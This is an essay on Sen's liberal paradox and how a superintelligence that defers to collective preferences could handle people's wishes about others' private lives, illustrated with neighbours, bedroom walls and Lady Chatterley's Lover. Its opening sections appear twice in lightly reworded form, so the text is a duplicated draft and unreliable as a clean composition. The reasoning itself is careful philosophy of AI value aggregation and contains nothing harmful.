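# Sen's liberal paradox and nosy preferences when a superintelligence defers to collective choice

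## Deferring to what people want, including what they want for each other

The liberal paradox is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into a decision. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that respect for unanimous wishes can conflict with even minimal personal liberty. The conflict arises because people care how others live, including what they read, whom they marry, and what they wear.

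The paradox bears on artificial intelligence because, on one common view, a very powerful AI should do whatever humanity collectively wants. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human or human institution, and it succeeds at whatever its designers built it to do. This report calls it a deferring superintelligence if it takes its goals from the combined preferences of many people rather than from its own fixed view of the good. Some of those preferences will be about other people's private lives, and the system will need a way to handle them.

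### Why hand the decision to everyone

A superintelligence might defer to people in several ways. It might put every question to a majority vote. It might act only where people agree, which is roughly the standard in *Aligned with Whom* (2022). Under that standard, an AI is socially aligned if its choices never contradict what society generally prefers, and where society is split, social preferences don't determine what the AI should do. Or it might work from what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

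All the versions stop a small group of designers from imposing its values on everybody else. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone. He supports this with a thought experiment about Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks a bystander what policy she would like the programmers to follow, and warns her that he will delete her own name from any advice she gives. She can't say "give it to me", and she doesn't want them to listen to Dennis. He then imagines terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and are honestly afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them to distrust their present opinions. He follows the advice they would give him, which is to distrust his own present opinions too and to consult the whole world, since they can't expect him to consult only their co-religionists.

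Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from political philosophy. He follows John Rawls in observing that reasonable people hold different beliefs about value and will continue to do so. Even designers who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone of it with evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful AI would force it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles, and one of the three candidates he examines is adding up people's views.

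Even when an AI defers to people, its designers still have to make choices. Yudkowsky concedes that leaving decisions to humanity is itself a decision. Gabriel points out that if an AI learns values from people, someone must choose which people, and whether to exclude the sociopathic or the fanatical. Designers must likewise choose how to treat wishes about other people's lives, and they make that choice even if they do nothing, because counting every wish equally is also a policy.

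### A courtyard and three neighbours

Social choice theorists start from social states, which are complete descriptions of how things are for everyone, including each person's private life. Each person ranks the states from best to worst, and the problem is to combine those rankings into a collective one.

Suppose three neighbours, Ada, Ben and Cleo, share a courtyard and must decide what to put in it. Everything else stays the same, so they are choosing among four social states, one for each possible use of the courtyard.

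| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | tree | bench | pond |
| Second | bench | pond | bench |
| Third | pond | tree | tree |
| Worst | paving | paving | paving |

All three neighbours rank paving last. The Pareto principle requires that if everyone prefers one state to another, the collective choice must rank it higher, so any rule that obeys the principle puts paving below the tree, the bench and the pond. The principle doesn't determine how to rank those three against each other, because the neighbours disagree about them.

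Majority rule can settle those. It ranks one state above another if more people prefer it. Ben and Cleo prefer the bench to the tree, Ada and Ben prefer the bench to the pond, and everyone prefers it to paving. The bench is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in one-to-one majority votes. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French thinker who also found that majority preferences can form a cycle, leaving no option that is best. If Cleo swaps her middle two options, putting the tree above the bench, then the tree beats the bench, the bench still beats the pond, and the pond beats the tree.

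Cycles are one instance of a wider problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), which argues for using these tools in AI, traces the modern field to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow wanted a rule that handles every possible set of individual rankings, always produces a collective ranking without loops, obeys the Pareto principle, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two. He proved that with three or more options, any rule that meets all these conditions makes one person a dictator whose preferences always prevail. Majority voting meets every condition except the one about loops.

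So a deferring superintelligence would face hard cases over courtyards even if nobody cared about anybody else's affairs. *Aligned with Whom* responds by falling back on what people clearly agree on, which makes the Pareto principle look like the safest rule to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls the principle arguably hard to give up, but describes one kind of exception, in which people agree only because they hold incompatible beliefs. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. This exception depends on uncertainty about what will happen. If the options are social states whose descriptions include the outcome, the men can't be wrong about who will win, and the exception no longer applies.

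### The colour of someone else's walls

Sen opens his paper by objecting that majority decision is illiberal. He argues that if you prefer pink walls to white, and the rest of society stays the same, society should let you have them even if most of the community would like them white. Society should also let you choose whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if a majority is "nosey enough to feel that you must sleep on your back".

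A nosy preference here is a preference about how other people live, whatever its motive. A person's personal sphere consists of the matters she is supposed to settle for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the idea precisely: if two social states differ only in which side one person sleeps on, that person's preference between them should determine society's.

In the neighbours' case, two social states differ only in the colour of Ada's bedroom, which is pink in one and white in the other. Ada prefers pink, Ben and Cleo prefer white, and majority rule ranks white higher by two votes to one. Majority rule is working as intended here. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that works for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to votes in the right direction (so that one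 voter's switch breaks a tie). These conditions make majority rule look fair, but they also prevent it from protecting Ada's choice. A rule that let her vote settle the colour of her own bedroom would not treat voters alike, and a rule that kept the room pink unless three quarters of the voters objected would not treat the options alike. Protecting a personal sphere therefore means giving up some of May's conditions for some questions, and somebody has to decide which questions those are.

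An obvious repair is to weight votes by how much people care, since Ada sleeps in the room and the others hardly see it. The encyclopedia reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that weighted voting maximises total utility if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to her stake, meaning the difference in utility between getting her way and not getting it. This helps Ada while the neighbours are few. If her stake is 100 and each neighbour's is 1, she wins against 99 of them, ties with 100 and loses to 101. Against a planet of eight billion people, she needs a stake billions of times larger than the average opponent's. The agreement standard does no better unless it requires literal unanimity. With one dissenter in eight billion, agreement is still near-universal by any ordinary measure, and *Aligned with Whom* gives near-universal agreement as an example of when a social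 preference is clear enough to follow.

Some nosy preferences are vices, but others have good reasons behind them, so the system should not ignore them all. Ben might want Ada's walls white out of spite, because he knows that she loves pink. Gabriel notes that some people want to harm others or to see them fail painfully. Cleo might find a pink bedroom indecent. Similar disgust has long shaped what people believe about each other's sexuality, which is another of Gabriel's examples. Ada's sister might be sure that Ada will sleep better in a white room. This is paternalism, and Yudkowsky thinks that people have an evolved tendency to meddle in others' lives "for their own good" that is too strong for anyone to trust. The man downstairs might know that the only pink paint in the shop contains lead, and that Ada has a small child. All four rank white above pink, and a standard voting rule takes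 only their rankings as input, not their reasons.

Whether a preference about how someone else sleeps is nosy depends on who that person is. It is ridiculous for a majority to want Ada to sleep on her back. But paediatricians want infants to sleep on their backs because it lowers the risk of sudden death, and nobody thinks the paediatricians should mind their own business.

Yudkowsky considers an AI that acts on each individual's own wishes, which would avoid what he calls a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He worries that a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult human being, even though the parents and nearly everybody else wish it for the child. If so, the AI might steer the infant away from growing up in order to respect its volition. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have the answer, and he allows that a later civilisation might side with the infants. Still, the example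 is a reason not to ban nosy preferences quickly, because the preference that protects the child is by definition nosy.

A deferring superintelligence would have at least one advantage over a vote, since it could probably find out why Ben wants white walls. That wouldn't settle whether it should act on what it learned.

### When interference costs nothing

People have always had nosy preferences, but countries that vote by majority have mostly not passed laws about the colour of people's bedroom walls. Much of the reason is the trouble involved. Someone has to draft the law and get it past the courts, the state has to pay inspectors to go into bedrooms, and the majority has to go on living beside the people it has angered. A voter who would mildly like the neighbours to have white walls doesn't care enough to go through all that.

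*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay on what would happen if designs of this kind worked as intended, considers a much darker wish, that of a narrow majority to oppress everyone else. It argues that in ordinary politics no entity can suddenly start oppressing a 49 per cent minority without loss or risk to itself, and that a narrow majority that barely cares will not vote for a policy that leads to civil war. Theorists developed the idea of a Condorcet winner for elections to offices with limited powers, within a system of formal and informal checks, not for an agent that could carry out any result in full. A superintelligence could have the walls repainted everywhere overnight and keep them white without inspectors, and Ada would have no neighbouring country to move to. Wishes too weak to survive a committee stage would be carried out as fully as any others.

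This argument seems right to me as a description of the difference, though it is easy to overstate how well the old costs worked.

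## Deferring to what people want, including what they want for each other

The liberal paradox is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that respect for unanimous wishes can conflict with even a tiny amount of personal liberty. The conflict arises because people care how others live, including what they read, whom they marry and what they wear.

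The paradox bears on artificial intelligence because one common answer to what a very powerful AI should do is whatever humanity collectively wants. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human or human institution, and it succeeds at whatever its designers built it to do. A deferring superintelligence is one that takes its goals from the combined preferences of many people rather than from a fixed view of the good. Some of those preferences will be about other people's private lives, and the system will need a way to handle them.

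### Why hand the decision to everyone

A superintelligence could defer to people in several ways. It might put every question to a majority vote. It might act only where people agree, which is roughly the standard in *Aligned with Whom* (2022). Under that standard, an AI is socially aligned if its choices never contradict what society generally prefers, and social preferences provide no guidance where society disagrees. Or the system might work from what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

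All the versions prevent a small group of designers from imposing its values on everyone else. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He supports this with a thought experiment about a man called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks a bystander what policy she would like the programmers to follow, and warns her that he will delete her name from any advice she gives. She therefore can't ask for the world herself, and she doesn't want the programmers to listen to Dennis. He then imagines terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them to distrust their present opinions. They would give him the same advice and tell him to consult the whole world, since they can't expect him to consult only their co-religionists, and he accepts this advice.

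Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from political philosophy. He takes from John Rawls the observation that reasonable people hold different beliefs about value and will continue to. Even if designers found the true moral theory, they could not persuade everyone of it with evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful AI would force it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. He examines three candidates, one of which is adding up people's views, though he finds the obstacles to it formidable.

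Designers still make choices when they build an AI that defers to people. Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. Gabriel points out that if an AI learns values from people, someone must decide which people, and whether to exclude the sociopathic or the fanatical. Designers must also choose how to treat wishes about other people's lives, and if they do nothing, every wish counts equally, which is also a policy.

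### A courtyard and three neighbours

Social choice theorists start from social states, which are complete descriptions of how things are for everyone, including each person's private life. Each person ranks the states from best to worst, and the problem is to combine those rankings into a collective one.

Suppose three neighbours, Ada, Ben and Cleo, share a courtyard and must decide what to put in it. Everything else stays the same, so there are four social states to choose from, one for each possible use of the courtyard.

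| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | tree | bench | pond |
| Second | bench | pond | bench |
| Third | pond | tree | tree |
| Worst | paving | paving | paving |

All three neighbours rank paving last. The Pareto principle requires the collective choice to rank one state above another whenever everyone prefers the first, so any rule that obeys the principle puts paving below the tree, the bench and the pond. The principle doesn't rank those three against each other, because the neighbours disagree about them.

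Majority rule can settle those. It ranks one state above another if more people prefer the first. Ben and Cleo prefer the bench to the tree, Ada and Ben prefer the bench to the pond, and everyone prefers the bench to paving. The bench is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in one-to-one majority votes. The term is named after Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French thinker who also found that majority preferences can form a cycle. If Cleo changes her mind about her middle two options and puts the tree above the bench, the tree beats the bench, the bench still beats the pond, and the pond beats the tree, so no option is best.

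Cycles are one instance of a wider problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces modern social choice theory to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow wanted a rule that handles every possible set of individual rankings, always produces a collective ranking without loops, obeys the Pareto principle, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two. He proved that with three or more options, any rule that meets these conditions makes one person a dictator whose preferences always prevail. Majority voting meets all of the conditions except the one ruling out loops.

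So a deferring superintelligence would face hard cases over courtyards even if nobody cared about anyone else's affairs. *Aligned with Whom* responds by retreating to what people clearly agree on, which makes the Pareto principle look like the safest one to rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls the principle arguably hard to give up, but describes one kind of exception, in which people agree only because they hold incompatible beliefs. Two men may both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting because each overestimates his chance of winning. This exception depends on uncertainty about what will happen, so it doesn't apply when the options are social states whose descriptions include the outcome.

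### The colour of someone else's walls

Sen's paper opens with the complaint that majority decision is illiberal. If you prefer pink walls to white, and the rest of society stays as it is, society should let you have pink walls, even if most of the community would prefer them white. The same goes for whether you sleep on your back or belly, even if a majority is "nosey enough to feel that you must sleep on your back".

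A nosy preference, as used here, is a preference about how other people live, whatever its motive. A person's personal sphere consists of the matters she should settle for herself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, if two social states differ only in which side one person sleeps on, that person's preference between them should determine society's preference.

Suppose two social states differ only in the colour of Ada's bedroom, which is pink in one and white in the other. Ada prefers pink, her neighbours Ben and Cleo prefer white, and majority rule ranks white higher by two votes to one. The procedure has worked as intended. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to votes in the right direction (so that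 one voter's switch breaks a tie). These conditions make majority rule look fair, but they also prevent it from protecting Ada's choice. Letting her vote settle the colour of her own bedroom would treat voters differently, and keeping it pink unless three quarters of the voters object would treat the options differently. Protecting a personal sphere therefore means giving up some of May's conditions for some questions, and somebody has to decide which questions those are.

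An obvious repair is to give more weight to people who care more. Ada sleeps in the room and the others hardly see it, so her vote would count for more. The encyclopedia reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that voting maximises total utility if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake, the difference in utility between getting her way and not getting it. This helps Ada while the neighbours are few. If her stake is 100 and each neighbour's is 1, she wins against 99 of them, ties with 100 and loses to 101. If eight billion people each care a little, her stake must be billions of times larger than their average. The agreement standard does no better unless it requires literal unanimity. *Aligned with Whom* gives near-universal agreement as an example of when a social preference is clear enough to follow, and one dissenter in eight billion would ordinarily count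 as near-universal agreement.

People have nosy preferences for different reasons, so it would be too simple to call them all a vice and have the system ignore them. Ben might want Ada's walls white out of spite, because he knows she loves pink. Gabriel notes that some people do want to harm others or see them fail painfully. Cleo might find a pink bedroom indecent. Gabriel also cites people's beliefs about each other's sexuality, which have long involved this sort of disgust. Ada's sister might be sure that Ada will sleep better in a white room. This is paternalism, and Yudkowsky thinks evolution has left people with too strong a tendency to meddle in other lives "for their own good". The man downstairs might know that the only pink paint in the shop contains lead, and that Ada has a small child. All four rank white above pink, and a standard voting rule takes only their rankings as input,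 not their reasons.

Whether it is reasonable to care how someone else sleeps depends heavily on who that person is. It is ridiculous for a majority to want Ada to sleep on her back. But paediatricians want infants to sleep on their backs because it lowers the risk of sudden death, and nobody thinks they should mind their own business.

Yudkowsky considers an AI that gives each individual her own wish, which would avoid what he calls a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He worries that a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult human, though the parents and nearly everybody else wish it for the child. If so, an AI that served only each infant's own volition might steer infants away from growing up. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have the answer, and he allows that a later civilisation might side with the infants. Still, the example is a reason not to ban nosy preferences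 hastily, because the preference that protects the child is nosy by definition.

A deferring superintelligence would have at least one advantage over a vote, because it could probably find out why Ben wants white walls. Knowing the reason would not settle whether it should act on it.

### When interference costs nothing

People have always had nosy preferences, but countries that vote by majority have generally not passed laws about the colour of bedroom walls. Much of the reason is that someone would have to draft the law and get it past the courts, somebody would have to pay inspectors to go into bedrooms, and the majority would have to live beside people it had angered. A voter who would mildly like the neighbours to have white walls doesn't want it enough to accept all that.

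*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay on what would happen if designs of this kind worked as intended, makes the point about a much darker wish, the wish to oppress a minority. In ordinary politics, no entity can suddenly start oppressing 49 per cent of the population without cost or risk, and a narrow majority that barely cares will not vote for a policy that leads to civil war. Theorists developed the idea of a Condorcet winner for elections to offices with limited powers, within a system of formal and informal checks. They did not have in mind an agent that could carry out any result in full. A superintelligence could repaint everyone's walls overnight and keep them white without inspectors, and Ada would have no neighbouring country to move to. Wishes too weak to get through a legislative committee would be carried out as fully as any others.

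The contrast is real, but the old obstacles to enforcement did not always protect private choices. Many states have imprisoned men for having sex with men in private, despite the difficulty of policing bedrooms. The obstacles also hindered good interference. The reluctance to enter private homes that protects people who paint their walls pink has also protected men who beat their wives. Easy and complete enforcement would reach those men too, which is a large point in its favour.

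A superintelligence might also resolve some of these quarrels. If Ben only minds seeing pink, it could give him glasses that make Ada's walls look white, and she could leave them pink. This works for people whose complaint is about their own surroundings. It wouldn't satisfy Cleo, who objects to the way Ada lives and would still object if she never saw the room again. No system, however clever, could fulfill both her wish and Ada's.

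Should a deferring superintelligence discount nosy preferences, either by leaving them out of the collective count or by giving them less weight? If it should discount some of them, is there a principled way to decide which? If it discounts none, the majority controls Ada's bedroom. But discounting all of them would also discard the downstairs man's warning about lead and everyone's wish that infants grow up. Discounting only some requires a test that drops Ben's spite and keeps the warning, and the designers must be able to defend that test to the people whose wishes it removes. If they can only say that they find some wishes nicer than others, they are deciding by their own values again, which deference was supposed to prevent.

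## Two readers and one book: Sen's theorem

Ada loses her pink bedroom under majority rule because two neighbours outvote her. A more modest system might avoid this by letting each person settle a few private matters and otherwise following only wishes that everybody shares. Sen showed, with an example of two people and one book, that these two rules can still conflict, even though a wish that everybody shares can never go against Ada's own.

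### The prude and the lewd man

The book is *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel for which Penguin stood trial for obscenity in Britain in 1960. There is one copy. A prude reads it, a second man (whom later writers call lewd) reads it, or nobody does, and these three social states are otherwise identical.

The prude would most like nobody to read the book. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man, whom he thinks gullible, to Lawrence. The lewd man would rather have either of them read it than nobody, but he would most like the prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of the prude having to get through it.

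| | The prude | The lewd man |
|---|---|---|
| Best | nobody reads | the prude reads |
| Second | the prude reads | the lewd man reads |
| Worst | the lewd man reads | nobody reads |

If the choice is between the prude reading and nobody reading, only the prude's own reading is at issue. He doesn't want to read, and a liberal society shouldn't make him, so it ranks nobody reading above the prude reading. If the choice is between the lewd man reading and nobody reading, only the lewd man's reading is at issue. He wants to read, so society ranks his reading above nobody reading. The collective ranking so far puts the lewd man reading first, nobody reading second, and the prude reading last.

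Both men prefer the prude reading the book to the lewd man reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks the last option on the list above the first. The collective ranking is therefore a cycle, and no option is best. Giving the book to the lewd man goes against a unanimous preference, giving it to the prude forces him to read something he doesn't want to read, and burning it stops the lewd man from reading something he wants to read.

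Neither man is confused, since each has an ordinary ranking from best to worst. Their agreement is odd, though, because the prude would rather not read the book himself and the lewd man would like to, yet both prefer that the prude read it instead of the lewd man. They agree on this because each cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. This follows from the rankings alone, without any measurement of feelings. The prude ranks reading the book himself between nobody reading it and the lewd man reading it, so the lewd man's reading is a bigger step down from his ideal than his own would be. Similarly, the lewd man ranks reading it himself between the prude reading it and nobody reading it.

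### What Sen proved

The book case shows that one set of preferences causes trouble for one way of assigning private choices, but Sen's theorem is general. He considers rules that take everyone's ranking of the social states and produce a collective ranking. He requires that every finite set of states have a best option, meaning at least one that the collective ranking places level with or above all the others. He then imposes three conditions.

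- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- The Pareto principle: the collective ranking always follows a unanimous preference.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states. If such a person prefers x to y, the collective ranking places x above y, and if she prefers y to x, it places y above x, whatever anyone else wants.

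The theorem is that no rule meets all three.

In a world of eight billion people, minimal liberalism requires only that two of them can each settle one matter in one particular set of circumstances. Ada might control the colour of her walls while the courtyard has a pond in it and lose that control when somebody plants a tree. Nobody would call a society free for meeting this condition alone, but the condition's weakness makes the theorem stronger, because any rule that protects more also satisfies it. Requiring two people instead of one also excludes a dictator, who would leave nobody else decisive over anything.

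Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) adds a caution about the phrase "social preference". Saying that society "prefers" that Ada sleep on her belly can simply mean that society puts some questions to a collective vote and leaves others to one person, and the group need not have an opinion about her posture.

### The proof

Ada and Ben are the two people with private choices. If they are decisive over the same pair of states, x and y, the collective ranking can't always match both their preferences, because Ada can prefer x to y while Ben prefers y to x. The two remaining cases are that their pairs share one state or none.

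Suppose that their pairs share one state. Ada is decisive over x and y, and Ben over x and z. Since the rule must handle every set of rankings, it must handle this one:

- Ada ranks x, then y, then z.
- Ben ranks y, then z, then x.
- Everyone else ranks y above z, and places x wherever they like.

Ada's choice puts x above y. Everyone prefers y to z, so the Pareto principle puts y above z. Ben's choice puts z above x. These rankings form a cycle, so no option is best. The book case has the same structure, where x is nobody reading the book, y is the prude reading it, and z is the lewd man reading it.

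Suppose instead that the pairs have no state in common. Ada is decisive over x and y, and Ben over z and w. The troublesome rankings are now these:

- Ada ranks w, x, y, z.
- Ben ranks y, z, w, x.
- Everyone else ranks y above z and w above x.

Ada's choice puts x above y, unanimity puts y above z, Ben's choice puts z above w, and unanimity puts w above x. The collective ranking is again a cycle. This completes the proof, because two pairs must share both alternatives, one or none.

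A concrete example makes the case with four states seem less artificial. In the earlier courtyard example, Ada prefers a tree to a pond, while Ben and Cleo prefer a pond to a tree. Ada also likes pink walls, which Ben can't bear to think of. Ben likes to sleep on his back, and Ada is convinced that this is ruining his health.

| State | Courtyard | Ada's walls | Ben sleeps on his |
|---|---|---|---|
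| x | pond | pink | belly |
| y | pond | white | belly |
| z | tree | white | back |
| w | tree | white | belly |

Ada's favourite is w, where she has her tree and Ben is on his belly. Next she ranks x, the pond with pink walls, then y, the pond with white walls. She puts z last because Ben is on his back, even though she has the tree. Ben likes y best, then z, then w, then x. If Cleo shares Ben's dislike of pink and Ada's worry about posture, all three prefer y to z and w to x. Yet Ada should be free to choose x over y, which differ only in her walls, and Ben should be free to choose z over w, which differ only in how he sleeps. Together these preferences form a loop, even though the two private choices concern different things and arise in different circumstances, unlike those of the two men who might read the same book.

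The proof uses each right in only one direction. In the book case, it requires that the prude can refuse the book and that the lewd man can take it, but not that the prude can read it. Sen's result therefore holds under a condition weaker than minimal liberalism, in which each person's preference must prevail in one direction but may lose in the other.

No loop can arise if each man has only a right to refuse, so that the prude can insist on nobody reading the book rather than him, and the lewd man can do the same. A loop would have to go from nobody reading to, say, the prude reading, and then return through unanimous preferences alone. But then the prude would himself prefer reading to nobody reading, so he would have had no reason to refuse. The argument works for any number of people. A superintelligence could promise everyone a veto that always returns things to one fixed state, and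 still follow every unanimous wish. Rights and unanimous wishes can conflict when the vetoes lead back to different states, or when people also have rights to do things that others would rather they didn't.

### Why Arrow's exits are closed

Arrow's theorem is more famous than Sen's, and people who design voting systems have come to accept it, partly because there are some reasonable ways to avoid its conclusion. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* lists five conditions for Arrow's theorem. Sen's theorem does not require two of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives and collective rationality.

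Collective rationality requires the group's ranking to be transitive. If it places A level with or above B, and B level with or above C, it must place A level with or above C. Sen requires only that there be a best option, and under that weaker requirement Arrow's remaining conditions are compatible. One rule that meets them ranks a state above another if everyone prefers it, and otherwise calls the two level. Everyone has a veto under this rule, and there is no dictator. It ranks the prude reading the book above the lewd man reading it, since both men prefer that, and places nobody reading it level with each of the others. This ranking isn't transitive, because nobody reading is level with two states that are not level with each other. But the prude reading and nobody reading are both best options.

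The rule is close to the agreement standard in *Aligned with Whom*, so that standard does escape Arrow's theorem. It does so by giving nobody a private choice. In the book case it does worse, because the one outcome it excludes is the lewd man reading the book, which is what would happen if each man decided for himself.

A rule that drops independence of irrelevant alternatives can use more than how people rank the two options being compared, such as how far apart those options stand on each person's list. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed a points system of this kind. With three options, each person gives 2 points to her favourite, 1 to the next and none to the last, and the group ranks the options by their totals. The Borda count always gives a transitive ranking, obeys the Pareto principle and has no dictator. In the book example, the prude reading gets 3 points,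 nobody reading gets 2 and the lewd man reading gets 1. This result requires the prude to read the book and overrides both private choices.

Measuring how strongly people feel doesn't help either. If the system could put numbers on each man's satisfaction and add them up, the total would always be higher with the prude reading the book than with the lewd man reading it, since both men prefer the prude to read it. If the prude's distaste were strong enough, the system might burn the book, but it would never give it to the lewd man. The proof uses only the order of people's preferences, so it also covers every rule that uses more information, as long as the rule must respect unanimity and the two private choices.

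A more desperate move, which Sen considers, is to give up on a collective ranking and only pick an option from whatever set is available. If the options are the prude reading the book and the lewd man reading it, the system picks the prude reading. If they are the lewd man reading and nobody reading, it picks the lewd man reading. If they are the prude reading and nobody reading, it picks nobody reading. Each choice respects the relevant principle, and without a ranking there is no loop. When all three options are available, the system picks one, say the prude reading.

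This works only because the conditions apply just to pairs of states. The prude has to read the book even though the option that nobody reads it was available, which his right should have prevented. The natural repair is to state the conditions for sets of any size, so that the system never picks a state if everyone prefers another available one, or if a person who is decisive over the two prefers the other. Then unanimity rules out the state where the lewd man reads, the prude's right rules out the one where the prude reads, the lewd man's right rules out the one where nobody reads, and no state is left to pick.

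### Whether to give up the Pareto principle

Sen concludes that "in a very basic sense liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle." Someone with even very mild liberal values may have to stop treating the principle as binding. This was provocative to economists in 1970, because they treated the principle as the one value judgement that nobody could dispute. Many also saw it as an expression of individual liberty, reasoning that a change that everyone wants interferes with nobody.

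He also considered the other conditions. One could restrict the domain to exclude rankings like those of the prude and the lewd man, but the example is so small and easy to imagine that this restriction is hard to justify. Mapping Ignorance is harsher about the related idea of persuading people not to care what others do, calling it "simple-minded" and utopian, since many social problems exist precisely because some people want to do what others consider bad. One could also reject minimal liberalism by denying that anything is purely personal. People have denied this about smoking marijuana, pornography and homosexuality, and Sen's theorem gives them no reason to change their minds. For anyone unwilling to go that far, the Pareto principle is the obvious condition to give up.

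A subtler attack looks at the reasons behind the agreement. The prude's preference for reading the book himself over letting the lewd man read it might be mere nosiness, in which case perhaps it shouldn't count. Sen sees two difficulties. First, a rule that takes in only rankings has no access to reasons, so this proposal abandons the whole framework rather than adjusting one of its conditions. Second, the ranking is poor evidence of the reason. The prude may be worried about how his neighbour will behave after reading a dangerous book, which is a concern about consequences, however silly in this instance. A superintelligence that could learn the reasons would be better placed to try this approach than an economist was in 1970.

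Other economists defended the Pareto principle. In 1971 Hillinger and Lapham published a comment, subtitled *Comment by Two Who Are Unreconstructed*, arguing in essence that Sen had misdescribed liberalism. Liberals protect choices that affect only the chooser. The prude minds very much if the lewd man reads the book, so the reading affects him, much as a factory's smoke affects the people downwind. Economists call these effects externalities, and liberals have never held that a person may impose them on others as he pleases. On this view neither man should have been decisive, so the principle stands and there is no paradox.

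In a reply printed alongside, Sen argued that such an effect can't be enough to remove a choice from the personal sphere. If a choice stops being private as soon as somebody minds it, liberty protects only the choices that nobody minds, and those need no protection. His original paper had already granted that externalities make Pareto optimality hard to achieve. He was asking whether a liberal should want to achieve it when the externality is one person's feelings about what another reads.

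I think Sen has the better argument about the book, but Hillinger and Lapham have found the weakness in minimal liberalism. The condition requires that some pairs of states belong to particular people, but it gives no way to tell which pairs. The lead paint in Ada's bedroom affects her child, and hardly anyone would defend her right to it by calling the child's interest an externality like the prude's. To separate the two cases, one has to distinguish between kinds of effect, as John Stuart Mill tried to do in *On Liberty* when he denied that a person's feeling for his own opinion is comparable to the feeling of someone offended by his holding it. The distinction is plausible, but it is a substantive moral view, and a deferring superintelligence was supposed to get its moral views from the people it defers to.

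### When people disagree about what is happening

Even if everyone accepted that each person should control her own private matters, they might disagree about whose matter a given choice is. Chung (2018) models this disagreement in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World*. Sen's rules use everyone's preferences over a common list of states. Chung's also use everyone's perspectives, so two people can see the same state as different things. His formal results imply that a workable choice consistent with people's basic rights quickly becomes unavailable as perspectives diverge.

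Suppose Ada wants to paint a caricature of a saint on her bedroom wall. She sees a choice between a decorated room and a bare one, which to her is plainly her own business. Cleo, who venerates the saint, sees a choice between a world in which somebody desecrates what she holds sacred and a world in which nobody does. She thinks a decent society would give her as much control over that as over her own prayers. If each person's description determines what falls within her personal sphere, Ada and Cleo are both decisive over the same pair of states, and they rank the two states in opposite orders. This is the case that ended the proof at once, without using the Pareto principle, so a liberal who had followed Sen and given up that principle would still face the contradiction.

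According to Mapping Ignorance, some people had hoped that allowing for different perspectives would soften the paradox, but Chung showed that rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle in this richer framework. Chung's own summary emphasizes the rights themselves, which seems to me the more worrying point for a global system. Neighbours who share a culture will mostly agree on which facts are about whom, but eight billion people won't, so somebody must decide whose description the system uses to draw the boundaries of their rights.

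The structure of the paradox doesn't depend on preferences either. *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation* finds a more general version for groups that form collective beliefs. Such a group may give experts the right to settle the questions they know about. Suppose a committee is inspecting a dam. The geologist settles whether the fault beneath it is active, the engineer settles whether the dam is unsafe, and every member accepts that if the fault is active, the dam is unsafe. The geologist thinks that the fault is active and therefore that the dam is unsafe. The engineer thinks that the dam is safe and therefore that the fault is inactive. Each expert's beliefs are consistent. But if the committee defers to each expert on her own question and accepts the point they all agree on, it concludes that the fault is active, that an active fault makes the dam unsafe, and that the dam is safe.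 This inconsistency comes from dividing authority over connected questions while also deferring to unanimity, and it arises even though nobody on the committee is nosy.

### What a deferring superintelligence can't promise

The theorem implies that no superintelligence can guarantee that it will always follow unanimous wishes, always leave at least two people one private choice each, and always have a best option to act on. More intelligence doesn't help, because the guarantees contradict each other. The system can't avoid the hard cases by doing nothing, since inaction also leads to one of the three states. If it lets the men act for themselves, the lewd man will presumably read the book, though both men would rather the prude read it.

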